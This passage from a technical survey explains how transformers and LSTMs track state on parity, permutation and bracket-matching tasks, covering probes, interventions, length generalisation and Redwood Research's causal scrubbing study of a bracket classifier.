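| All rearrangements of five objects | 120 | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

The brackets and the line of squares, which require only overwriting, were among the easiest. But the order of difficulty does not always match the theory. The even rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group inside the non-solvable group of even rearrangements of five, yet the smaller group needed more layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger automaton's states may give the network more information during training. The strings, at only 100 symbols, are also too short to show whether the number of layers needed stays fixed or grows with log T.

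Training was also unreliable. On parity, the best run of a two-layer network reached 99.8 per cent accuracy, but the median was 83.0 per cent. The results therefore show that gradient descent can find shortcuts, but they do not show that it usually does.

Attention patterns gave some indication of how a trained network tracks a marker on the line of squares. Each symbol moves the marker left or right, and the marker stays put if the move would take it past an end. Liu and colleagues had designed a two-layer solution that adds up the moves and then finds the last time the marker was at an end, because moves before then don't affect where it is now. In a trained four-layer network, a first-layer head spread its attention evenly, and some heads in the last layer attended to the most recent positions at which the marker had reached an end. This matches the design, but Liu and colleagues did not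 alter the attention to check that the output depended on it.

### Failures outside the training distribution

If a transformer solves parity by counting the 1's, and its feedforward layer has memorised the parity of each count, it should fail on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues tested this without looking inside the network. They trained networks on strings of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length with different proportions of 1's. The transformers' accuracy fell as the number of 1's moved away from 20, while an LSTM's remained perfect.

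A tree would be less likely to fail this way, since it only combines K's and F's, however many 1's the string contains. The errors are therefore indirect evidence for counting. The network also did worse on unusually low counts than on unusually high ones. Low counts mostly occur near the start of a training string, so the network may have learned to associate them with early positions. Training with randomly shifted positions greatly reduced this problem.

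After training on strings of 40 symbols, the networks were also much less accurate on longer strings, for both parity and Dyck-(2,4). Random position shifts helped here too, but did not make the networks perfectly accurate.

The training experiments in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* support the same conclusion. Transformers did not generalise to longer sequences even at the lowest level of the paper's hierarchy, while models with recurrent layers generalised fully on the first three levels. The paper also tests commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models. They did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their accuracy fell as sequences grew longer, to almost zero on the hardest problems.

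### Two ways to compose permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for the tree inside trained networks. The networks read a sequence of permutations of three or five objects and predicted the arrangement after each permutation. With five objects, this task is as hard as simulating any finite-state machine. They mainly used Pythia and GPT-2, two families of small language models, and trained them on sequences of 100 permutations.

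Every permutation is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The parity of the final arrangement is the number of odd permutations in the sequence modulo 2, so a network can compute it with the counting method. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible answers. Li and colleagues considered four algorithms: applying the permutations one at a time, computing the answer in a fixed number of layers, composing the permutations in a tree, and finding the parity first and the rest of the answer with a tree.

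To tell these apart, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, and with it the final arrangement. They ran the network on the changed sequence but, at one layer, replaced the activations at the first t positions with those from the original run. If the network gave the original answer, it was still using information about the first permutation from those positions. If its answer still matched the changed sequence, that information had already moved to later positions. They also trained linear probes to predict the state and its parity from the activations at each layer.

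| Algorithm | Positions to overwrite to restore the answer | States a probe can read | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | one more with each layer | one more with each layer | no earlier than the state |
| Fixed number of layers | all of them after a certain layer | all of them after a certain layer | all after a certain layer |
| Tree | twice as many with each layer | twice as many with each layer | no earlier than the state |
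| Parity, then tree | as for the tree if the two answers have the same parity | twice as many with each layer | all after a few layers |

The trained networks fell into two groups, which matched the last two rows. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the first two algorithms, even for three objects, where a solution with a fixed number of layers exists. That solution tracks the parity of the swaps and a count modulo 3. The networks in the parity group computed the parity this way but used a tree for the rest.

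Attention patterns were consistent with the grouping. Some early heads in the parity group attended almost only to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones. With three objects, the highest score was 90.1 per cent in a parity network and 3.3 per cent in a tree network. With five objects, the highest scores were 83.6 and 5.9 per cent, respectively.

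A linear probe can miss information that a network has. In some of the tree networks, no layer had a linear direction for parity, even though the networks predicted the exact arrangement, which determines the parity.

Both groups of networks were accurate up to about the training length, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer sequences. In the parity networks, predictions of the arrangement became unreliable at shorter lengths than predictions of its parity, as expected if these networks compute the two separately. In the tree networks, both became unreliable at the same lengths. The tree networks usually generalised better and learned faster.

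A network's size had little influence on which algorithm it learned. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the tree and the parity method, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia networks mostly learned the tree if they had been pretrained on text and the parity method if they had not. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed which algorithm the network learned. Li and colleagues could also steer the choice by training a network on another task first. Training it to predict parity led it to the parity method, even in pretrained Pythia networks. Training it to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, whose symbols came in clusters like the words of a topic, led it to the tree. Training on documents of random symbols had no effect.

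These proportions are less certain than the two groups themselves, because Li and colleagues classified the networks in these comparisons by their errors after 10,000 training steps and did not repeat the probes and interventions. They also call the patterns in the table "necessary, but not sufficient" for each algorithm. For example, attention in the tree networks formed a rough tree with extra and crossing connections, which may be several overlapping trees.

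### Writing out each state

A transformer can run an automaton one symbol at a time if it outputs each state and reads it back before computing the next. This is a form of chain of thought, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each new state takes a full pass through the layers, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of updates.

Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on strings in which symbols and states alternate. Writing the states did not by itself improve generalization to longer strings, because the network could still use the old shortcut without relying on them. When they also biased attention towards recent positions, the network kept perfect accuracy on strings with unusual counts and on strings about three times the training length.

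Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied what happens inside a network during one of these steps. They used three automata with 60 states each, including sums modulo 60 and the even rearrangements of five objects. The network first read all the input symbols and then wrote the states in order. When they replaced activations with those from another run, replacements in the feedforward layers had the largest effect, especially in the late layers at the position of the previous state.

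With 60 symbols and 60 states, there are 3,600 combinations of symbol and previous state, and 60 of them lead to each next state. Many feedforward neurons responded mainly to the combinations that lead to one state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0 per cent of the neurons in the twelfth and last layer to a state on this basis, compared with 79.6 per cent in the eleventh layer and 38.7 per cent in the tenth. About 15.5 per cent of the last layer's neurons responded to exactly the 60 combinations that lead to their state. Two inputs activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same next state, and different neurons otherwise.

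Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network contains the automaton. The grouping of neurons is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the next state is also the network's output. Any accurate network must separate the 60 possible outputs somewhere near its last layer, however it computes them.

Their experiments with wrong states are more informative. An error in any written state except the latest barely affected the next prediction, while an error in the latest reduced accuracy to 1.7 per cent. This shows that the network depends on the latest state, as a finite-state machine does, but not that it applied the right transition to the wrong state. In these automata that would always give a wrong answer, but random guessing would also score about 1.7 per cent, or one in 60. One would have to check whether the network wrote the state that follows from the wrong one.

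After the network was trained on data with such errors, its accuracy with a false latest state rose to 89.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues propose that this network recovers the true state from its activations at the previous step, so it would no longer rely only on what it has written. A network can also combine written steps with shortcuts. When the training data left out some of the states, probes could decode the next three states from the activations at a single position, and the later states appeared in deeper layers.

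The network was nearly perfect on sequences of 20 symbols, the longest in its training data, but its accuracy fell to 52.7 per cent at 23 symbols and to zero at 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths. One likely reason is that the network has to find the right input symbol for each step, and the distance to it changes with the length of the sequence. In Liu and colleagues' strings, the symbol is always next to the previous state.

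*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) examines state tracking in much larger language models that act as agents, including Qwen3-8B. One experiment compares ways of changing the model's answer about the value of a file's lock. Changing the activations along the direction from which a probe could read the value most accurately had much less effect than changing them along the average difference between runs with different values. Changing only the component along this second direction worked about as well as replacing all the activations at the last position.

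### What it means to implement an automaton

A network can compute the parity of every prefix of `1101` by processing one symbol at a time, by combining symbols in a tree, or by counting the 1s. If "the network implements the parity automaton" means only that the network gives the right parities, the claim is about behaviour. Usually the claim means that the network's intermediate values correspond to the automaton's states and affect one another in the same order. The tree and the counter do not satisfy this stronger claim, and interventions could show the difference.

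In a network that works one symbol at a time, changing the state after the third symbol from even to odd also changes the answer after the fourth. In the tree, the final value at position 3 has no influence on position 4, so the same change would affect only the third answer. But position 4 does depend on the combined effect of symbols 3 and 4, which is F after the first layer. Replacing that F with K would change the fourth answer from odd to even and leave the third unchanged. The automaton has no variable that corresponds to this combined effect.

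A counter would react differently again. Changing its count from 3 to 1 would leave the answer odd, and changing it from 3 to 2 would make the answer even. Changing it to a count that never occurred in training could produce either answer.

A program that composes transition functions in pairs can therefore be a causal abstraction of a network that uses a tree, but the step-by-step automaton is not. The overwriting experiments of Li and colleagues support the pairwise program but do not fully test it. Because the experiments replaced everything up to a given position, they show how far information has travelled, but not whether a particular position holds the product of particular permutations.

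## Counting single-type brackets by averaging in transformers

A transformer can track bracket depth with the same kind of averaging that lets it count 1's. Parity depends on the exact count, but for Dyck-1 the network only has to distinguish whether the depth is above, at or below zero, so it doesn't need to memorise an answer for every possible count.

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every position up to and including the current one, and the value it reads is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing bracket. At position t each weight is 1/t, so the head outputs

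a_t = (v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_t) / t = d_t / t

where d_t is the depth. On the string `(()(` this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Output of the head | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Dividing d_t by t doesn't change whether it is positive, zero or negative. If the output is positive, a closing bracket is legal next; if it is zero, the string may end; and if it is negative, the string is already invalid. The head can also read 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. It then outputs the proportion p of opening brackets, and a later layer can compute d_t/t as 2p − 1.

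### The cost of dividing by position

The head computes the average afresh at every position, so it carries no error forward and doesn't drift like an LSTM's counter. But each bracket affects the average less as the string gets longer. At position t, the outputs for neighbouring depths differ by 1/t, which is 0.33 at position 3 and 0.01 at position 100. The output also doesn't identify the depth by itself, since 1/3 can mean depth 1 at position 3 or depth 33 at position 99.

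Finite precision therefore limits how long a string the head can handle. If the network stores numbers with p binary digits after the point, 1/t rounds to zero once t exceeds 2^(p+1). With ten digits, the network cannot distinguish depth 1 from depth 0 after position 2,048. Each extra digit doubles this limit. Floating-point numbers can represent much smaller fractions, but rounding errors in the sum can leave a small remainder when the true depth is zero.

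A trained network may well fail earlier, at the layer that tests for zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, lists the test x > 0 among the functions that a feedforward layer can only approximate. The layer's output is continuous, so it must rise from 0 to 1 over some interval. For example, it can compute min(1, 49x) for positive x. At depth 1 this gives 1 at position 49, 0.49 at position 99 and 0.33 at position 149. Training on strings of up to 50 symbols never requires a steeper slope, and a network with this slope and a threshold of 0.5 would fail to detect a single open bracket at position 99.

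Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can amplify small signals. If a vector contained only d_t/t and −d_t/t, rescaling would turn it into (1, −1) at every positive depth, however long the string. But the vector usually holds other information too, which limits the amplification.

### Hahn's limits on self-attention

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers cannot handle certain languages at every length. His strongest results are for hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Fixing some of the symbols in a long string can make such a network's output depend on only a bounded number of the others. The network therefore cannot recognize even Dyck-1 at every length. If the first fifth of a string is all opening brackets and the last fifth is all closing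 brackets, the middle still determines whether the string is balanced, but the network's output depends on only a few of the symbols there. An averaging head avoids this problem because every symbol affects its output.

However, hard attention can recognize a^n b^n. With suitable information about positions, a head can check for a b in the first half of the string or an a in the second half, and the network rejects the string if either is present. Success on a^n b^n is therefore weak evidence that a transformer counts.

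Hahn proved that in a transformer with ordinary soft attention, changing one symbol before the end of a string of length n changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. For example, flipping one bracket changes the averaging head's output by 2/n. Hahn then considered how well such a transformer can predict the next symbol. As strings get longer, its cross-entropy on parity approaches that of guessing from symbol frequencies, and its cross-entropy on Dyck-2 stays a fixed distance above the optimum.

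Hahn does not state this theorem for Dyck-1, but similar reasoning seems to apply. As strings get longer, depths 0 and 2 produce nearly equal averages. An output function with a limited slope must then give a closing bracket nearly the same probability at both depths, although it is legal only at depth 2.

The theorem does not limit accuracy. A network could still keep every legal symbol just above a threshold and every illegal one just below it, even if the gap shrinks with length. Hahn notes that proving equally strong limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. The results also do not rule out success at any fixed maximum length, although the network may need more heads, more layers or larger weights as that maximum grows.

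### Averaging in trained transformers

*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) extends the averaging method to Shuffle-k by giving each bracket type its own pair of coordinates. An opening bracket has the values +1 and −1 in its pair, a closing bracket has −1 and +1, and both have zeros elsewhere. Setting all the attention keys to zero makes the weights equal, so one head computes d_t/t and −d_t/t for every type at once. On `([)]`, the averages are 1, 1/2, 0, 0 for round brackets and 0, 1/2, 1/3, 0 for square ones. Neither sequence goes below zero and both end at zero, so the string is in Shuffle-2. To accept or reject whole strings, the network needs another layer to check for negative values at earlier positions.

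Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained small transformers to predict the legal next symbols and scored them on whole strings, as they had their LSTMs. Some networks received an encoding of each symbol's absolute position. Others got information about order only from a mask, which limits each position to attending to itself and earlier ones. All the networks in the table scored 100 per cent at the training lengths. The table shows their accuracy on two ranges of longer strings. For Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2, the training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the two longer ranges were 52 to 100 and 102 to 150.

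| Language | Mask only, longer | Mask only, longest | Position encodings, longer | Position encodings, longest | LSTM, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | 100% | 93.0% | 85.2% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Shuffle-4 | 100% | 98.8% | 46.6% | 20.8% | 99.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 99.9% | 94.0% | 50.4% | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 100% | 100% | 62.1% | 5.3% | 97.8% |

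As in the LSTM experiments, these results are averages over the five best hyperparameter settings. Position encodings probably hurt performance because the networks had never been trained on the encodings for later positions.

To see how the networks did this, Bhattamishra and colleagues examined the smallest one that generalised well on Shuffle-2. Its attention was nearly uniform, and the values for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. The attention block's output correlated at about 0.99 with depth divided by position.

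They did not intervene on the network, but this evidence is stronger than most correlations. In a one-layer transformer without position encodings, earlier symbols can affect a prediction only through attention. If the attention weights are equal, the average retains only the proportion of each symbol. On Dyck-1, this is a single number that determines d_t/t. Uniform attention would therefore be almost enough to establish the mechanism in such a network.

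### Languages on which averaging fails

A counter machine can reset its counter to zero, which a single averaging head cannot do. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this with a version of Dyck-1 in which the symbol `#` cancels everything before it. The string `(#()` belongs to this language because `()` is balanced, while `#(()` does not. Both strings contain the same symbols and end in the same one, so a one-layer network whose only positional information comes from its mask gives the same output after each. These networks got 45.1 per cent of strings right at the training lengths. Two-layer networks got 100 per cent right at those lengths and 99.2 per cent on longer strings.

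Depth limits cause a different problem. After a run of opening brackets, d_t/t is 1 however long the run is. Dyck-(1,2) allows another opening bracket after `(` but not after `((`, and a transformer with only a mask cannot distinguish these prefixes, even if it has many layers. LSTMs made no errors on Dyck-(1,2), while transformers with only a mask scored 7.8 per cent at the training lengths. Position encodings raised this to 74.6 per cent, but accuracy on longer strings was 3.1 per cent.

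Dyck-(1,2) is the easier language in automata theory because it doesn't require a counter, but it was harder for the transformers. If they had used one state for each depth, Dyck-(1,2) should have been at least as easy for them as Dyck-1, so this result counts against that explanation.

A start symbol would remove the obstacle. If every string begins with a marker whose value is 0, the average after n opening brackets is n/(n + 1), which rises with n. A second head can obtain 1/(n + 1) by averaging values that are 1 at the marker and 0 at every bracket. The network can then test whether depth has reached m by checking whether the first average is at least m times the second.

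### Depth probes and the word "stack"

*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* uses probes to look for depth in the activations. Tiwari and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with four heads on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. Unlike the best networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues, these had position encodings. For each bracket type, a separate probe predicted the current depth from the layer's output. The probes ranged from linear classifiers to six-layer networks. The data came from 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, with 2,000 of them held out.

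Even the linear probes were accurate, while the same probes trained on random labels did about as well as chance. Accuracy was higher on Shuffle-k than on Dyck-1 and rose with k. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because the depth of each type changes less often when there are more types. Each type also has fewer brackets in a string of a given length, so it usually reaches a smaller range of depths, which should make the depths easier to classify.

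It may seem surprising that a linear probe can recover depth from an averaging head, since that requires multiplying d_t/t by t. However, a linear classifier only has to give the correct depth the highest score. If the activations contain both d_t/t and 1/t, it can score each candidate depth c by

c · (d_t/t) − (c²/2) · (1/t) = (c·d_t − c²/2) / t

which is highest at c = d_t. The probes would therefore succeed whether the network averages over the string or stores a running count. The network doesn't need the exact depth for its predictions, only whether it is zero.

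Tiwari and colleagues also checked their probes on a transformer known to compute depth. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights, to build a network for Dyck-1. The probes recovered depth from this network, so they can detect the variable when it is present.

Probing an untrained transformer would be a useful control in addition to the random labels. Attention weights in an untrained transformer are often nearly equal, so it may already average the brackets. If probes could recover depth from it too, their success after training would be weak evidence of what training had added.

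None of these tests can distinguish a stack from a counter. With one bracket type, a stack can hold only copies of the same symbol, so the only information it contains is its height. Pushing adds one to the height, popping subtracts one, and an empty stack is a count of zero. Shuffle-k requires the network to track more heights, but not the order in which brackets of different types were opened. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence and describe the depth of each stack as the value of a counter. A network could in principle represent the height as a row of filled slots, but a depth probe would not reveal this. Evidence for a stack has to come from a language such as Dyck-2, where two stacks of equal height can hold different brackets.

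Tiwari and colleagues leave open whether the depth their probes find affects the predictions. Singh later tested this by removing a depth direction.

### Counting programs and length generalization

Averaging heads can do more than track one depth. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) describes what these heads can compute as a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and use the results as conditions for further counts. A uniform attention head computes each count divided by the position, but comparisons still give the right answer because both sides have the same divisor.

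A C-RASP program for Dyck-1 counts both kinds of bracket, marks every position at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and counts the marks. On `())(` it computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening | no | no | yes | no |
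| Marks so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program accepts if the two bracket counts are equal at the end and there are no marks. It rejects this string because of the mark at position 3. C-RASP cannot express parity.

The C-RASP hypothesis is that transformers generalise to longer strings on a task if and only if some C-RASP program solves it. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the "if" part for an idealised form of training. For each length n, this training selects a transformer that is correct on all strings of up to n/2 symbols and nearly minimises a measure of complexity, which penalises layers, heads, numerical precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the selected transformers are correct on all strings of up to n symbols once n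 is large enough.

Ordinary training does not follow this procedure, and the proof does not establish how large n must be. Huang and colleagues also allow units whose output jumps from 0 to 1 when the input reaches zero. This seems important for Dyck-1, because with only max(0, x) units the slope of the zero test would have to grow with length, while the guarantee requires the weights to stay bounded.

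Experiments have supported the hypothesis. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports tests on regular languages, with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Across random seeds, transformers stayed accurate on languages in C-RASP and became less accurate on the others as strings got longer. Because the languages were regular, these tests do not cover unbounded counting.

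One apparent counterexample is a restricted form of parity, in which a string must contain an even number of a's and no more than k of them. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program can list the permitted counts, yet transformers fail to generalise even for k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, respond by estimating how many training strings a learner needs. Their upper bound grows exponentially with k for restricted parity, but only polynomially for checking that a string has more than k a's. In their experiments, transformers also generalised much better on the second task. The bound makes the failure on restricted parity less surprising but doesn't fully explain it, because an upper bound cannot show that so many strings are necessary.

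These bounds apply to two fragments of C-RASP, neither of which contains Dyck-1. No algorithm can compute a general bound on how long the training strings must be for all of C-RASP. One fragment matches what transformers can do at fixed precision, and it cannot subtract one count from another. This agrees with the rounding calculation for the averaging head, which at fixed precision can count brackets only up to some length. Zetzsche and colleagues note that for any maximum length, a program in this fragment can reproduce any C-RASP program on all strings up to that length, and the reproducing program's size grows only polynomially with the maximum.

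## A bracket classifier tested by causal scrubbing

The C-RASP program for Dyck-1 checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point in the string. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines a small transformer that seems to make nearly the same two checks by averaging. It also introduces a method for testing explanations of this kind.

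The network has three layers with two attention heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Every position can attend to every other, including later ones. The network's answer depends on the final vector at a start marker, which comes before the first bracket.

Most of the 100,000 training strings were random strings of even length, with enough balanced strings added to bring their share to about 26 per cent. The rest included tricky strings that had fooled other networks. The Redwood researchers tried to explain only how the network classifies the random strings, on which its accuracy is 99.99 per cent. It does poorly on the tricky ones. Random strings are an easy test, as Dave and colleagues found with LSTMs, so even a complete explanation of how the network classifies them might not cover strings that are almost balanced.

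### Depth as a share of opening brackets

The textbook algorithm is the depth counter, which must never fall below zero and must end there. According to the Redwood researchers, the network differs in two ways. It works from right to left, probably because its answer comes from the left end of the string. It also tracks shares instead of depths. Let p_i be the share of opening brackets in the suffix that starts at position i. If this suffix has L symbols, then

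closing brackets − opening brackets = L(1 − 2p_i)

The left side is the depth as measured from the right end, so it is negative exactly when p_i is above 1/2. A string is balanced if p_1 = 1/2 and no p_i is greater than 1/2. The researchers call the first condition the equal-count test and the second the horizon test. (One sentence of their account gets the horizon test backwards and fails strings whose share drops below 1/2.) On `())(` the two tests disagree:

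| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Suffix | `())(` | `))(` | `)(` | `(` |
| Share of opening brackets | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Depth from the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Horizon test | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The string has two brackets of each kind, so it passes the equal-count test. It fails the horizon test at position 4 because nothing closes the last bracket.

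The network also checks that the first bracket is an opening one, and it combines this check with the equal-count test. The check is logically redundant. If a string has equal numbers of both brackets but starts with a closing one, the suffix from position 2 has one more opening bracket than closing brackets, so the string fails the horizon test there. In `)(()`, for example, p_2 is 2/3.

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

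1. A head in the first layer spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current position and all later ones. This is the averaging head of the previous section, working from the other end of the string. Opening and closing brackets contribute nearly opposite vectors, with a cosine similarity of −0.995 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The head's output is therefore close to (2p_i − 1)u, where u is a fixed direction.
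2. The feedforward parts of the first two layers turn these shares into yes-or-no answers. They compute the combined count and first-bracket test at position 1, and the horizon test at every position.
3. One head in the second layer and one in the third copy the result of the combined test from position 1 to the start marker. These are the count heads.
4. The other head in the third layer, the horizon head, looks for a failure of the horizon test at any position and writes the result to the start marker.

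The researchers derived the formula for the averaging head at positions with an opening bracket. These positions are enough for the horizon test, because depth measured from the right can only fall below zero at an opening bracket. This restriction may also explain the redundant check, since the network could rely on the share at position 1 only if the string starts with an opening bracket.

A plot of the two third-layer heads' effects on the output only partly supported the explanation. According to the explanation, the count head should treat a string as balanced if it fails only the horizon test, but for about half of these strings, the head pushed the output towards "unbalanced".

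### The scrubbing procedure

Unlike most interchange interventions, causal scrubbing makes swaps that should not change the network's performance if the hypothesis is correct, and it makes as many as possible at once. The hypothesis must specify the important parts of the network and assign a variable to each, such as the result of the horizon test.

1. Pick a random reference string and note whether it is balanced.
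2. For each important part that feeds the output, pick another random string that agrees with the reference string on the variable assigned to that part. Use the part's activation on this other string.
3. If the hypothesis also specifies what that part reads, repeat step 2 for each of its inputs.
4. Give the unimportant parts their activations on a random string, with no requirement that it agree on anything.
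5. Compute the output from this mixture and compare it with the correct answer for the reference string.
6. Repeat many times and average the loss, here the cross-entropy.

Suppose the reference string is `())(` and the hypothesis covers only the three heads that write their results to the start marker. One possible choice of strings is:

| Part of the network | Requirement | String used |
|---|---|---|
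| Count head, second layer | passes the equal-count test | `(())` |
| Count head, third layer | passes the equal-count test | `()()` |
| Horizon head | fails the horizon test | `((((` |
| Everything else | none | `))()` |

If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer "unbalanced", even though it has not processed the reference string and two of the four strings are balanced.

Redwood Research takes the replacement activations from other strings because the network may never produce the more common replacements, zero and the average activation. Using those values could make the network fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

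The score is the proportion of the loss recovered:

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

The original network has a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs among the strings raises the loss to 4.30. A perfect hypothesis would score 100 per cent, and one unrelated to the network's behaviour would score about zero.

### Results

Each row of the table comes from 2,000 scrubbed runs.

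| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-count test and horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| First-bracket check added | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| First-bracket check, with the count heads' inputs specified | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| First-bracket check, with the horizon test split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Horizon test split by position, with an adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
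| Specified inputs and adjusted share combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The increase from 88 to 93 per cent is good evidence for the first-bracket check. Without the check, the procedure can pair a balanced reference string with a count-head activation from `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The count heads treat such strings as unbalanced. Adding the check rules out these swaps, and the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

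The researchers next specified that the count heads read the averaging head's output at position 1 and the identity of the first bracket. The score fell to 88 per cent, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and can be wrong in more ways. It stayed at 88 per cent when they preserved only the part of the averaging head's output that the formula (2p_i − 1)u predicts and swapped the rest freely.

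In a control, the researchers took the averaging head's output from an entirely random string, and the score was still 84 per cent. They considered the four-point difference significant, but it is small enough that little of the score depends on this part of the explanation. One reason is that the two tests overlap. If each bracket in a string of 40 is equally likely to be opening or closing, about three quarters of all strings fail both tests, so the horizon head can reject them without the count heads.

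A harsher test split the horizon test by position. The horizon head's input at each position came from a different string, which had to agree with the original only on the test at that position. The score fell to 77 per cent, and the loss on balanced strings was 3.61. One false alarm at any position is enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". If each position had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a third of the 40-bracket strings would contain at least one.

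Some of the false alarms had an identifiable cause. The averaging head does not attend only to the current and later positions, but also gives some weight to earlier ones. The researchers therefore defined an adjusted share:

adjusted share = b × (share before position i) + (1 − b) × (share from position i onwards)

Here b is the total weight on earlier positions, which is always less than their proportion of the string. If a string has equal numbers of both brackets, the shares before and after any point lie on opposite sides of 1/2, or both equal it. The extra weight on the suffix then puts the adjusted share on the same side of 1/2 as the suffix's own share, so the adjusted and original tests agree. They can disagree on other strings. In `)))(`, the suffix from position 4 has a share of 1, but with b = 0.6 the adjusted share is 0.4. This string passes the adjusted test but fails the equal-count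 test. Using the adjusted share raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent.

This improvement also helps show whether the network tracks shares or depths, which most of the other scores cannot do. Causal scrubbing uses a variable only to decide which strings can replace one another. Testing whether a suffix's share exceeds 1/2 groups strings in the same way as testing whether its depth is negative, so a hypothesis about depth would permit the same swaps and get the same score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general point with sorting algorithms. If a hypothesis claims only that some part of a program sorts a list, the method cannot tell which sorting algorithm that part uses. The adjusted share permits different swaps from depth, and its higher score supports averaging, as do the attention pattern and the nearly opposite vectors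 for the two brackets.

The test of the combined hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 strings and recovered 72 per cent of the loss. The loss was 1.22, almost exactly the sum of the losses for the hypothesis's two halves, 0.53 and 0.68.

### Worse than a constant guess

A score of 72 per cent sounds respectable, but one of the researchers later pointed out that a model that ignored its input would do better. If it always gave a 26 per cent probability that the string is balanced, its loss would be

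−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.57

This is about 87 per cent on the loss-recovered scale. Only the hypothesis with the first-bracket check and no further details scores clearly higher.

Almost anything scores well on this scale because the baseline comes from shuffling the outputs of an extremely confident network. Shuffling makes the network wrong on 39 per cent of the strings and gives a loss of 4.30, so each error has an average loss of about 11. The same confidence also makes the scrubbed network look worse than it is. The researcher argued that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to make them less confident would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

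The accuracies support a modest version of this reply. The scrubbed network is right 82 per cent of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time. If one kept the scrubbed network's answers and gave each a probability of 82 per cent, the loss would be about 0.47. The combined hypothesis therefore preserves some information about whether a string is balanced, but much less than the original network has. But Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that other people could not be expected to care about such scores without very extensive justification.

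### False hypotheses that score well

Redwood Research acknowledges that the method tends to miss errors involving correlated variables. If two variables almost always agree on the test strings, a hypothesis that uses the wrong one permits almost the same swaps as a hypothesis that uses the right one. For example, the plain equal-count test scored 88 per cent, and the researchers could not tell from that score that a first-bracket check was missing until they tried adding one. They did not see this as a fundamental flaw, because the first hypothesis had captured much of what the network does, but they found that small inaccuracies added up as the hypotheses became more specific.

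Some scores also rose in a way that the researchers concluded was not legitimate. The horizon head's input at each position is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. When the researchers took these contributions from several strings instead of one, the score for the unadjusted horizon test rose from 77 per cent to 81 with two groups of contributions and to 84 with four. This more specific hypothesis permitted more swaps, which should not have improved the network's performance. Mixing the contributions probably diluted the signals that caused false alarms.

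They proposed adding an adversary who can make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way affects the score most, or require certain activations to come from the same string. Here the adversary would require all contributions at a position to come from the same string, and the score would return to 77 per cent.

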